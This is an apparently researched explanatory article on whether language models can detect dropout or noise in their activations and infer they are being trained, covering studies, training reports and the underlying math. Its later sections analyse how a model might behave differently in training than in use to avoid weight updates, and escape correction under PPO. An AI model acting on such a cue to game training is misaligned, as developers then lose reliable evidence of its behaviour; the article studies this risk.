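# Would a language model trained without dropout still treat internal noise as a sign that it is being trained?

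## Dropout, noise and the question of whether a model can tell it is being trained

Dropout is a method of training neural networks that randomly switches off part of the network at every training step. Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto introduced it in 2012 to stop networks from memorising their training examples. Engineers normally turn it off once training ends, so a network running with dropout is usually being trained. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, might in principle detect the disturbance in its own workings and take it as a sign that it is being trained.

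Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) at the AI safety organisation LawZero found in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* that eight language models can notice dropout or random noise in their activations, and that two of them can partly identify which was applied. The models' developers mention neither technique in their technical reports. This makes the result odd, because a model trained without dropout has no obvious reason to recognise it. The result does not show that the models take such a disturbance as a sign that they are being trained, because the LawZero team did not ask them about training.

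### Activations, training and use

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which combines the numbers it receives using stored multipliers called weights and passes the result to the next. The last layer's output gives a probability for every token that could come next. The numbers computed along the way, called activations, change with every text, while the weights stay fixed unless the model is trained further. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) examined OLMo 3 32B, an open model that has 64 layers and carries 5,120 numbers per token from each layer to the next.

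A training step begins with this same computation, the forward pass. The model reads text and gives probabilities for the next token at each position. The training program compares these probabilities with the tokens that actually came next, works out which direction to shift each weight to reduce the error, and shifts all the weights slightly. When someone uses the model after training, the program runs the forward pass to produce an answer and doesn't change the weights.

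Training updates the weights after the forward pass, so the update cannot affect the activations in that pass. With the same text and weights, a forward pass in training is identical to one in use, up to rounding, unless the developer adds something during training, such as dropout.

Developers train a language model in stages. Pretraining, by far the largest, teaches the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text and produces the base model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on examples of good answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers, one marked as better, and makes the better one more probable. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training makes those that earn a reward more probable. The order of the stages varies. Among the models that *Represented but misread* (2026) compares, OLMo 2 7B went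 through them in the order above, while Apertus 1.5 8B had RL before DPO. Both models' developers released checkpoints (saved copies of the model) after each stage, so outsiders can look for the stage at which an ability appears.

### Dropout and Gaussian noise

Dropout is a regularizer, a change to training meant to stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) introduced the original version, which omitted each hidden unit with probability 0.5 every time a training example was presented, so that no unit could rely on particular other units being there. At test time all units were present, with their outgoing weights halved to compensate. On a standard set of handwritten digits, dropout cut an ordinary network's errors from 160 to about 130.

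Current software makes the correction during training instead. As PyTorch's *Dropout*, a documentation page for a widely used programming library, defines the operation, each number becomes zero with probability p, the dropout rate, and the program multiplies the survivors by 1/(1 − p). For an activation hᵢ:

h̃ᵢ = mᵢ · hᵢ / (1 − p), where mᵢ = 0 with probability p and mᵢ = 1 otherwise.

The rescaling preserves the average of each activation, so the program can pass the numbers through unchanged during evaluation. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014), which set out the method in full, uses p for the probability of keeping a unit, while PyTorch uses it for the probability of dropping one, so p = 0.8 in the paper corresponds to p = 0.2 in PyTorch.

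Gaussian noise removes nothing. The program adds to each activation a random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ:

h̃ᵢ = hᵢ + εᵢ, where εᵢ ~ N(0, σ²).

In this example, dropout at p = 0.2 randomly zeroes the third of five activations and multiplies the other four by 1/0.8 = 1.25. For comparison, the table also shows one draw of Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5.

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | h₅ |
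|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.5 | −1.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| After dropout, p = 0.2 | 0.625 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Noise drawn, σ = 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| After Gaussian noise | 0.8 | −1.8 | 2.1 | 1.5 | −0.6 |

Both operations leave the averages unchanged over many draws, but they spread the values differently. Dropout disturbs each activation in proportion to its size. At p = 0.2, the standard deviation is half the activation's magnitude, or 1.0 for the third entry and 0.2 for the fifth. The Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 everywhere. With five numbers, a single draw may not show the difference, because dropout at this rate zeroes none of them about a third of the time. With 5,120 numbers, it zeroes roughly 1,024, which anyone who inspects the list directly will see. In the LawZero set-up, though, dropout acts on a layer's output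 before the network adds that output to a running total, so later layers receive a sum with some contributions missing but few exact zeros.

Dropout is a much better sign of training than Gaussian noise, though it has had other uses too. Srivastava and colleagues also ran trained networks with dropout still on and averaged the predictions; about 50 random runs per test case matched the usual method. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (Camuto, Willetts and colleagues, 2020) analyses Gaussian noise as a regularizer for training, while Fornasiere and colleagues describe it as something researchers add when a model is in use, to make its outputs more varied. A model that correctly recognised Gaussian noise would therefore learn rather little about whether it was being trained.

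### Situational, training and evaluation awareness

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, and its ability to use that knowledge. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) defines it more strictly. The model must know in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like it, be able to recognise which of those stages it is in, and understand that this knowledge is about itself. The paper illustrates the last requirement with Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia. He reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt has to take a daily medicine, but does nothing about it until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt.

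Berglund and colleagues note that two stages may be identical for the model, in which case it cannot tell them apart. Dropout would make the stages differ for the model even if the text were exactly the same.

Training awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is in training rather than in real use (deployment). Evaluation awareness is its ability to tell that someone is testing it. Researchers have studied evaluation awareness far more, mostly through cues in the text. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) treats it as the capability to distinguish evaluation from deployment, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that models now make this distinction more commonly than a year earlier. Unlike cues in the text, a signal from dropout would not depend on what the prompt contained.

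Developers use a model's behaviour in training as evidence of how it will behave in use. This evidence is good only if the model behaves the same way in both situations, and a model that can tell it is being trained could behave differently.

### Five links between a perturbation and a change in behaviour

A perturbation is any deliberate change to a model's activations, such as dropout, noise or an added vector. For one to alter a model's behaviour by way of training awareness, five things have to hold:

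1. The perturbation leaves a trace in the model's later activations.
2. The model can report the trace, for example by picking out the sentence that the experimenters disturbed.
3. The model attaches the right word to it, such as "dropout" or "noise".
4. The model infers "I am being trained".
5. The model acts on that inference.

Each link needs its own evidence. The best-measured gap is between a change leaving a trace in a model's activations and the model being able to report it. Rubin and colleagues gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a vector to its activations on one of them, and asked which sentence had changed. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input, to answer the same question. After 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining, the probe was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, which is chance with nine options.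 In the released base model, the figures were 99.1% and 89.6%.

The trace appears even in an untrained network. With random weights, the probe reached 37.2%, compared with 11.3% when the researchers shuffled the labels. These numbers come from a particular set-up, in which the added vector was four times as long as a typical activation vector. When the team inserted it at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the released base model's score dropped from 89.6% to 37.7%.

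Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found the same gap in models that anyone can download. Ferrara asked eight of them, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, whether something had altered their computation, and their answers distinguished real interventions from sham ones no better than chance. In the two models where Ferrara had calibrated the intervention's strength, a linear probe on the same activations was right in 95.8% and 75.0% of cases. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but with less confidence after a real intervention.

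This seems to conflict with the LawZero finding, but both can be right. Ferrara altered one internal component at a time, whereas Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed every layer across a whole sentence, and mostly in larger models.

A model could report that something happened to the second sentence without being able to identify it as dropout or noise. Fornasiere and colleagues expect that a simple probe could easily separate the two. They are puzzled by how a model connects the difference to what it has learned about the words "dropout" and "noise", since the experiment is apparently the first time it has been subjected to either.

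A model may know that engineers use dropout in training, and correctly label the disturbance as dropout, without concluding that it is being trained itself, as in the example of Brad Pitt's amnesia. It could also connect these facts and reach another conclusion. Most of the LawZero prompts announce that the user will apply perturbations, so the sensible guess would be an experiment. A model that knew its developers had never used dropout would have grounds to conclude that this was *not* its training. If such a model still treated the noise as a sign of training, it would be relying on how engineers train networks in general.

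A model could also infer that it is being trained without acting on the inference. *EvalDetectBench* distinguishes the capability to recognise a test from the propensity to consider whether one is under way and act on it, and measures only the capability. There is some evidence that models act on the belief that they are being tested. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites work in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly that they were under evaluation. The same paper warns that nobody can yet reliably infer what a model will say about its situation from how it represents that situation, or what it will do from what it says.

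Fornasiere and colleagues offer an argument about incentives in training. When the expected answer differs from the one a model considers best, giving its own answer during training leads to a weight change that the model sees as damaging, while giving the same answer in use does it no harm. This would give the model a reason to behave differently in the two settings, but only if it has preferences about its own weights and can already tell the settings apart.

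### Where the association could come from

If models do associate dropout or noise with training, they could have acquired the association from three sources.

- Text about machine learning could supply it, because papers, textbooks and code in the pretraining data describe dropout as something engineers switch on for training and off afterwards.
- Fine-tuning could supply it, because at that stage developers reward a model for accurate statements about itself, which might tie general knowledge about networks to the model's own case.
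- Noise used as a regularizer could supply it, because a model whose developers really did disturb its activations has met the disturbance and training together, many times over.

To learn the link between noise and training from text, a model would need out-of-context reasoning, which is the use of facts learned in training that do not appear in the prompt. Learning it from a regularizer would require experience of one, which a model trained with neither dropout nor noise lacks. It can be hard to establish whether a given model was trained this way. A technical report with no mention of dropout is weaker evidence than a developer's statement that the rate was set to zero, and developers can apply dropout at a single stage of training. In 2012, Hinton and colleagues applied dropout only when fine-tuning a network that had been pretrained without it, which reduced the errors on handwritten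 digits from 118 to 92.

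## What training reports say about dropout and noise in current models

Dropout rates in language models fell during the 2010s, and by 2023 some developers had stopped reporting dropout. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, trace the decline from 0.5 in Hinton's 2012 paper to 0.1 in BERT, GPT-2 and T5, which Google and OpenAI released in 2018 and 2019. Meta's 2023 report on the first LLaMA model gives no dropout rate. Fornasiere and colleagues cite the Falcon models of the same year as another case without dropout. Some researchers instead used variants of dropout that switch off whole layers or attention heads at random.

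### Why pretraining can do without dropout

A network overfits when it trains on the same examples repeatedly, because it can then reduce its error by memorising them. The image classifiers of 2012 trained on the same set of pictures many times. A large language model usually trains on most of its pretraining text only once, in a single pass called an epoch. Memorising one passage does little to help it predict the next, so dropout has little overfitting to prevent. Dropout still has a drawback, because every training step uses a network with parts missing.

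Liu and colleagues noted that nobody had tested this reasoning thoroughly, and trained matched models with and without dropout. They trained BERT-base, which fills in missing words, on a 10-billion-token sample of web text. They also trained two Pythia models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which predict the next token as chatbots do. They applied dropout at p = 0, 0.1 or 0.3 to each layer's attention block, which moves information between tokens, and its MLP block, which processes each token separately. They also tried "early dropout", which is turned off after the first 35% of training.

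| Measure | What it tests | Models | Result without dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Predicting text held back from training | BERT, Pythia | Better |
| BLiMP | Preferring the grammatical sentence in a pair, across 67 phenomena | Pythia | Better |
| SQuAD | Answering questions about a passage, after fine-tuning | BERT | Better |
| MNLI | Judging whether one sentence follows from another, after fine-tuning | BERT | Slightly better |
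| MEND | Changing a stored fact by editing weights | BERT | Better, after enough pretraining |
| ReFT | Changing a stored fact by editing activations | BERT | No clear difference |

Early dropout also made the models worse. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, p = 0.15 did less damage than p = 0.3 but still slowed learning compared with no dropout. To explain the MEND result, the team suggests that dropout leads a network to store several independent copies of a fact, so editing one leaves the others in place. If so, training with dropout changes a model's internals in ways that last after dropout is turned off.

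The fine-tuning in these experiments used dropout, at 0.1 for SQuAD and 0.15 for MNLI, even for the models pretrained without it. Liu and colleagues turned it on for SQuAD because they went through that data more than once. They recommend abandoning dropout only for single-pass pretraining.

The team released its code and pretrained models, which could help show whether a model recognises dropout better if it has been trained with it, a question that Fornasiere and colleagues leave open. The models can be compared directly because they share an architecture and training data and differ in dropout. They are small, though. The smallest model in the LawZero tests had 8 billion parameters, and a 1.4-billion-parameter base model might fail to report dropout in words whether or not it was trained with it. Teaching both versions to report a disturbance and seeing which learns faster would be more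 informative.

### Microsoft's return to dropout

*MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on its reasoning model of the same name, shows that a developer can still choose dropout at the largest scale. The model has about a trillion parameters and uses about 35 billion of them for each token. Microsoft AI pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens with dropout at p = 0.15, applied to each layer's output just before the network adds that output to its running total. Each output holds 6,656 numbers per token, so dropout zeroed about 1,000 of them. Two further training phases, on another 3.55 trillion tokens, used the same settings except where the report notes a change, and it notes none for dropout.

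Microsoft AI acknowledges that, to its knowledge, high dropout is not standard practice. The company kept it because it worked well with weight decay, a regularizer that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Dropout also improved results on a series of test models of increasing size. Liu and colleagues had found that the same dropout rate, 0.15, was harmful at 1.4 billion parameters.

Repeated data may explain the difference. Microsoft AI's pretraining made 1.03 passes through its data overall, but the model trained on the mathematics data an average of 5.28 times, the code 2.22 times and the other science and engineering text 2.17 times. These three sources made up about three quarters of the training tokens, while the model trained on only part of the ordinary web text. The company was concerned about memorisation and limited further repeats of heavily memorised sources in the next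 phase. However, it does not attribute the benefit of dropout to repetition, and the two sets of models also differ greatly in size and design.

The LawZero team disturbed almost exactly the same place in its eight models, but MAI-Thinking-1 was not among them. It would be a good model to test because it has already had long exposure to this disturbance, while the others were supposedly exposed to it for the first time in the experiment.

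### The evidence on the eight tested models

Fornasiere and colleagues rely on the models' technical manuals for their claim that the eight models were never exposed to dropout or Gaussian noise in training, but they quote no passage that gives a dropout rate of zero. Public information about these models mostly shows only that their developers did not report using dropout. A developer who doesn't mention dropout may have thought the setting too routine to report, or may have left it at the software's default.

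The Qwen family matters most here because both models that partly identified the perturbation, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B, belong to it. According to the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), the developers set dropout to 0.1 during supervised fine-tuning of the first generation to prevent overfitting. They also used weight decay and a limit on the size of the gradients, the quantities that determine each weight update. They appear to have deliberately stopped using dropout in the next generation. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) lists weight decay and the gradient limit as measures against overfitting in fine-tuning but does not mention dropout, even though the developers went through more than 500,000 examples twice.

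Neither report covers the later models that LawZero tested. If the developers had brought dropout back for fine-tuning, the success of the two Qwen models would be less puzzling, but it would still be unclear why Qwen3-14B did not match Qwen3-32B, which is from the same generation. Another possible explanation is that the 2023 report was in the later models' pretraining data, and they learned from it that Qwen models are trained with dropout.

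*OLMo* (2024), the report on the first generation of Olmo models, lists settings for supervised fine-tuning and DPO, with no entry for dropout. The lists include weight decay and gradient clipping even though both were set to zero, so the developers would probably have listed dropout if they had used it. LawZero tested a much later model, Olmo 3.1 32B, but the developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training code, so outsiders can look up the dropout setting.

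The premise that models are trained without dropout is weakest for Seed-OSS-36B. *Seed-OSS Open-Source Models Release* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) reports that the model was trained on 12 trillion tokens and does not mention dropout. But Hugging Face's *SeedOss*, the documentation for running the model in a popular software library, lists a default residual dropout of 0.1. Residual dropout usually acts at the same point in the network as the dropout in Microsoft's model. Hugging Face describes the defaults as similar to those of Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, the version LawZero tested.

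Seed-OSS's configuration describes how software should build the network, and its dropout value of 0.1 may be left over from an earlier experiment or a template, so it does not show that ByteDance trained the model with dropout. Still, 0.1 would be an odd setting for a model that never had dropout, and only ByteDance can say whether it was used in training. Seed-OSS was not one of the two models that identified the perturbation, so any dropout in its training was not enough to produce that ability.

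There is less evidence for the other three families. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the model's pretraining as similar to Gemma 3's, so a reader has to look for particular settings in an earlier report. The report on the first Llama generation gives no dropout rate, but LawZero tested a later model, Llama 3.1. For Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small, the claim depends on LawZero's reading of the manuals.

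### Other disturbances during training

Other kinds of disturbance can affect a model pretrained without dropout. A model can learn to recognize training from such a disturbance in its internal state only if the disturbance reaches the activations in the forward pass and is rarer in use than in training.

Dropout in adapters meets both conditions. Developers often fine-tune models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the model's weights fixed and trains small matrices added alongside them. These matrices form an adapter, and developers can apply dropout to it even if the original model had none. *LoRA Dropout as a Sparsity Regularizer for Overfitting Control* (2024) used a rate of 0.5 on all eight tasks of a standard language-understanding benchmark, with DeBERTaV3-base, a small model for classifying text. Dropout inside an adapter disturbs only the adapter's contribution, a smaller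 change than disturbing every layer's whole output. It also mostly affects models that someone has customised after release, whereas LawZero tested the developers' own versions.

Simulated quantization also affects the activations. Quantization rounds each number in a model to one of a small set of values, which take fewer bits to store, so the model needs less memory. In quantization-aware training, the developer imitates this rounding so that the model learns to tolerate it. Google did this for Gemma 4, with a phone format that stores weights in two or four bits and activations in eight. The rounding would be a poor sign of training because its purpose is to make training resemble use. The report also separates the quantized models from the "raw" ones. LawZero tested gemma-4-31B-it, whose name doesn't mention quantization, so that model may never have gone through this step.

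Many developers also train with low-precision arithmetic to save time. Microsoft AI used 8-bit numbers for most of the large multiplications in the forward pass, and *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares ways of training with a 4-bit format, including on a 30-billion-parameter model. Ordinary rounding disturbs the activations, but it is not random, since the same input always gives the same error. Whether rounding errors could indicate training depends on how people later run the model, because the errors shrink if they use higher precision than the developer did and grow if they compress the model to save memory.

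Both projects also use stochastic rounding, which is random. It rounds a number up or down with probabilities that keep the average correct, so 2.3 becomes 2 with 70% probability and 3 with 30% probability. But both developers apply it to gradients, which the training program computes after the forward pass, so it cannot act as a signal within the same training step.

### Dropout in reinforcement learning

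Developers have a particular reason to avoid dropout in reinforcement learning. The model first writes a set of answers. The training program then runs the model over those answers again, and compares the probability it now gives each token with the probability it gave when writing. In Microsoft AI's version, which follows a widely used method, the comparison is a ratio:

r = π_new(token | prompt and earlier tokens) / π_old(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

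Here π_old is the model that wrote the answer, and π_new is the model being updated. Before the first update, the two have identical weights, so r should be exactly 1. Suppose the model gave a token a probability of 0.50 when writing the answer, and dropout lowers it to 0.40 in the second computation. Then r becomes 0.8, as if training had already made the token a fifth less likely, although only the random dropout mask differs. Even small rounding differences between the software that writes answers and the software that trains the model can disrupt learning in this way, and Microsoft AI changed its infrastructure to remove them.

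Leaving dropout on while the model writes causes a different problem, because random parts of the model are then switched off as it produces its answers. *Bittensor Agent Arenas as a Trajectory Primitive* (2026) reports that a shopping agent based on Qwen3-4B was accidentally left in training mode, the software setting that activates dropout, while it generated answers, and that this corrupted the data. The developers now switch to evaluation mode first. During that practice run, a Qwen3 model was producing text with dropout on while it really was being trained.

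Training software does not always turn dropout off. AReaL, an open-source reinforcement-learning library from inclusionAI, can disable dropout but does not do so by default. This makes no difference for a model whose configuration sets every dropout rate to zero. But Hugging Face's default settings for Seed-OSS set residual dropout to 0.1, so a developer who started from them could train with dropout without having chosen it.

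These practical problems make dropout less likely in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning, where developers often repeat a small dataset. Dropout is therefore less likely to trigger the behaviour that worries Fornasiere and colleagues. Developers have the strongest reason to keep dropout off in reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers and receives rewards for them, and so has the most opportunity to behave differently during training. In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, where dropout is easier to justify, the training text already supplies the answer, and the model only assigns probabilities to it.

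## What theory says noise during training can teach

A model trained with dropout in every pass would learn to give steady answers despite the noise. It would have no particular reason to learn that the noise means training, because it would never have been trained without it. Fornasiere and colleagues, however, suggest that such a model would have an incentive to distinguish training from use.

### How large the disturbance is

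Dropout disturbs activations strongly even at modest rates. The rescaling keeps an activation's average at its original value h, while the average of its square is

(1 − p) · h²/(1 − p)² = h²/(1 − p).

Subtracting the square of the average gives the variance:

Var = h²/(1 − p) − h² = h² · p/(1 − p).

The standard deviation is therefore |h| · √(p/(1 − p)). At p = 0.1, the typical disturbance is a third of the activation's size. At 0.15, the rate in Microsoft's model, it is 42%, and at 0.5, Hinton's original rate, it is as large as the activation. Disturbances of these sizes are easy to see by comparison with the undisturbed numbers, but a model doesn't have those, so it would have to detect them from what its activations usually look like.

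For a fair comparison, Gaussian noise should have the same total variance as dropout, so σ² should be p/(1 − p) times the average of h². For the five activations in the earlier example, p = 0.1 gives σ = 0.38.

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | h₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original activation | 0.5 | −1.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Standard deviation under dropout, p = 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
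| Standard deviation under matched Gaussian noise | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Even with the variance matched, dropout disturbs the third activation five times as much as the fifth, and only dropout leaves exact zeros in the layer's output.

The zeros soon disappear into the network's running total, but the uneven spread remains. Suppose a unit in a later layer computes a weighted sum of the disturbed activations, with weights wᵢ. The variance of that sum is

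- under dropout: p/(1 − p) · Σ hᵢ²wᵢ²
- under Gaussian noise: σ² · Σ wᵢ²

Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, note that the noise dropout adds to a unit's summed input can be roughly Gaussian, because it combines many small random effects. One unit's value would then reveal little about whether dropout or Gaussian noise had disturbed it. But dropout disturbs units that rely on large activations more than the rest, so a model could in principle distinguish dropout from Gaussian noise by comparing units.

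### Why noise in training makes outputs steadier

Training with noise is roughly equivalent to training without it and adding a penalty for sensitivity. To see why, write the loss (the error that training reduces) as a function L of the activations, and add a small random disturbance δ with mean zero. A second-order expansion gives

L(h + δ) ≈ L(h) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ,

where g is the slope of the loss and C its curvature. Averaged over many draws, the slope terms vanish because each δᵢ has mean zero. The terms that multiply two different disturbances vanish because the disturbances are independent. This leaves

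average loss ≈ L(h) + ½ Σᵢ Cᵢᵢ · Var(δᵢ).

The penalty is ½σ² Σ Cᵢᵢ for Gaussian noise and ½ · p/(1 − p) · Σ hᵢ²Cᵢᵢ for dropout.

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked this out for noise added to a network's inputs. For squared error, Bishop showed that the penalty simplifies near the best solution to

½σ² Σ (∂y/∂x)²,

summed over all inputs x and outputs y. The network pays a cost whenever a small change in an input would change an output. Wager and colleagues compared Gaussian noise with dropout in simpler statistical models. In linear regression the expansion is exact, and the dropout penalty on each weight is scaled by the square of the input it multiplies.

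Camuto and colleagues extended the analysis to Gaussian noise on the activations of every layer. The noise at each layer adds a penalty that depends on how strongly the network's output responds to that layer's activations. Networks trained with this penalty instead of noise had a similar loss on test data. Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, analysed dropout in the same way and tested their analysis on language models, including transformers, the design current models use. They could replace dropout with a penalty of this kind, as long as they also imitated the randomness that dropout adds to the weight updates.

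The expansion assumes a small disturbance, but a third of an activation's size is not small. Wei and colleagues acknowledge the problem and argue that expanding around the next layer could avoid it. The formulas probably predict the direction of the effect better than its size.

Suppose a network has to output 1. If it copies a single activation of 1, dropout at p = 0.1 gives the output a standard deviation of 0.33. If it averages ten activations that each equal 1, the standard deviation falls to 0.11, which reduces the penalty. Training with dropout therefore favours spreading a computation over many units, as Hinton's group intended.

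### Steady outputs and readable traces

The disturbance can still be detectable when the output is steady. In the example, dropout disturbs each of the ten activations as much as it would disturb a single one, and there is a 65% chance that at least one of them is zero. A different unit that compared the ten with one another would detect this, even though their average barely changes.

The penalty applies to whatever affects the loss on the training text. If that text contains no questions about whether something disturbed the model's activations, training doesn't directly shape how the model would answer one. Training may still indirectly weaken the trace a disturbance leaves, since a network that damps disturbances in its early layers leaves less of them for later layers to detect. A linear probe on models trained with and without dropout could measure this.

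Later layers also react to disturbances in models that never had dropout. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, knocked out one attention layer of a language model trained without any form of dropout and found that another layer compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation across several model families when they removed single attention heads, which are parts of an attention layer. The repair was incomplete and varied from prompt to prompt, sometimes overshooting. Some of the disturbance therefore remains, and later layers could also detect the repair itself.

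*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a related reaction during normal operation. In five of the seven model families examined, a layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had added to the running total. When the researchers doubled the previous layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. In Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer reversed the contribution almost completely in some directions but strengthened it by about half in others. Random noise spreads over all directions, so some of it would probably be amplified.

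The two exceptions were GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, and Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the dropout built into both designs may be the reason. This is plausible because a network that writes something and then cancels it exposes both steps to dropout, so it incurs the penalty twice. If they are right, training with dropout changes how layers interact. But the comparison covers a few model families that also differ in other ways.

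Fornasiere and colleagues found that the same models could detect noise in their activations and still give steady answers. Qwen3-32B picked out the disturbed sentence with 100% accuracy. It also answered questions about the content of disturbed sentences correctly more than 95% of the time, up to a dropout rate of 0.54, at which the typical disturbance is slightly larger than the activation. However, the questions were very easy, such as which of two sentences was about animals, so accuracy on harder tasks might have fallen at lower dropout rates.

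### Why constant noise would not come to mean training

To learn that noise is a sign of training, a model needs a contrast between passes with noise and passes without it. Suppose a developer uses dropout in every training pass, and let A be a behaviour that training rewards, such as answering politely.

1. Training changes the weights only in response to the loss on training passes.
2. All of these passes contain noise.
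3. The rule "do A when there is noise" and the rule "always do A" produce the same behaviour in every one of them, and so the same loss.
4. No gradient therefore favours one rule over the other.
5. The first rule also requires the model to detect noise, which brings it no benefit, so any pressure towards simpler solutions favours the second.

The two rules differ only when the model is in use, after the noise is gone and the weights have stopped changing. Dropout alone therefore doesn't teach a model to connect noise with training. It doesn't rule the connection out either, because a model that had acquired the first rule in some other way would perform no worse by keeping it.

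Nobody appears to have tested this argument with dropout, but experiments with markers in text provide good evidence for it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (*Homeopathic Learning*, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on lists of numbers generated by a copy of the model that had been told to answer in German. Every training prompt contained the name Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered ordinary questions in German, with or without the name. When the researchers added many similar lists from the normal model, with other names or none in the prompts, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time when the question mentioned Michael and never otherwise.

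They explain this with a simple regression model. If the name and the task always occur together, the data cannot show whether the German depends on the name or the task, and regularization favours the task. Examples without the name separate the two. Dropout in every training pass is like a name in every prompt, because no training examples lack it.

In one run that broke this pattern, a smaller model, Gemma-3-4b, reached 74% German with 100,000 examples and no contrasting data. This shows that a model can learn a behaviour when a marker is always present. It doesn't show that the model tied the behaviour to the marker, because the result is also compatible with the rule "always do A".

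Prior knowledge is a more serious limit on the argument. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every example. Without the instruction, the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals. The instruction was as constant as dropout would be, yet the model tied Spanish to it because it already associated those words with Spanish. In another of their experiments, a meaningless marker had no such effect on the behaviour they wanted to contain.

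Tan and colleagues also used prompts whose relevance depended on an invented fact. The prompts worked only after the researchers had taught the model that fact. By analogy, constant dropout could become tied to behaviour in training if the model already recognised dropout and took it as a sign of training. Dropout would then strengthen a link that the model had learned elsewhere, most likely from text.

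### Dropout in some stages only

Training can include both noisy and clean passes if a developer uses dropout in one stage but not another, as Qwen's developers may have done with their first generation of models. If pretraining has no dropout and supervised fine-tuning does, noise occurs with conversations, while web pages, books and code are processed without it. A model could then learn to predict a helpful answer when it detects noise.

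That would be a link between noise and a kind of text. Both stages are training, so the contrast between them doesn't distinguish training from use. The link would also help the model little, because the format of a conversation already shows what kind of text it is. And because the stages follow one another, fine-tuning has no clean passes to maintain the contrast, whereas Clarke and colleagues mixed noisy and clean examples.

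Using dropout in pretraining but not in reinforcement learning could even teach the opposite association. The model would write answers and earn rewards only in passes without noise, so it would be more likely to associate rewards with the absence of noise.

Ordinary training doesn't supply the right contrast, but a developer could, for instance by fine-tuning a model to say whether noise is present.

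### Clean answers and noisy updates

Reinforcement learning can mix clean and noisy passes within a single stage. For example, the model might write its answers with dropout off, and the training program might then compute the updates with dropout on. Only the noisy passes produce gradients, so the model isn't trained on a contrast between the two. The gradients push the model towards answers that earned rewards when written without noise. Because both kinds of pass use the same weights, the clean behaviour normally changes too.

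However, a model that already behaved differently with and without noise might escape correction. Suppose it gives the rewarded answer A 99% of the time with noise and the unrewarded answer B 99% of the time without. When it writes answers without noise, it will mostly write B and receive little reward. The update is meant to make B less likely, but it is computed with noise, where B already has a probability of only 1%. The ratio r of the new probability to the old is then about 0.01. PPO, a widely used method, ignores an answer once r has moved too far in the direction of the update, so it would make no change. When the model occasionally writes A, r is 99, and PPO ignores that as well.

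This split would not help a model deceive its developer. Rewards depend on answers the model writes without noise, as it does for users, so the developer would see any poor results. Dropout that is on only during updates gives the model no signal while it is choosing what to write.

Dropout could give such a warning if it were also on while the model writes. Hausknecht and Wagener (2022), in *Consistent Dropout for Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, tested this arrangement in small networks that controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. Training went much worse when they drew new random masks for the updates. On one robot task at p = 0.1, PPO reached 61% of the score it got without dropout, and A2C, which doesn't limit its updates in the same way, scored nothing. Reusing the masks from the first pass in the update raised the scores to 95% and 77%.

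This fix makes dropout practical in reinforcement learning, and it also adds noise to the passes in which the model chooses its answers. A language model trained with it would have a cue that it was being trained. By the contrast argument, training still wouldn't teach the model what the cue meant, but a model that had learned from text that dropout is used in training could use it.

### The incentive to behave differently

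Fornasiere and colleagues describe an incentive for a model to give the expected answer in training and so avoid a damaging update. This incentive has a basis in how updates work. In supervised fine-tuning, the push on the model's output for a given token is roughly proportional to one minus the probability that the model gave the expected token. The push is almost zero when that probability is 99% and strong when it is 10%. A model that recognised training and predicted the expected answers only during training would therefore keep its weights nearly unchanged.

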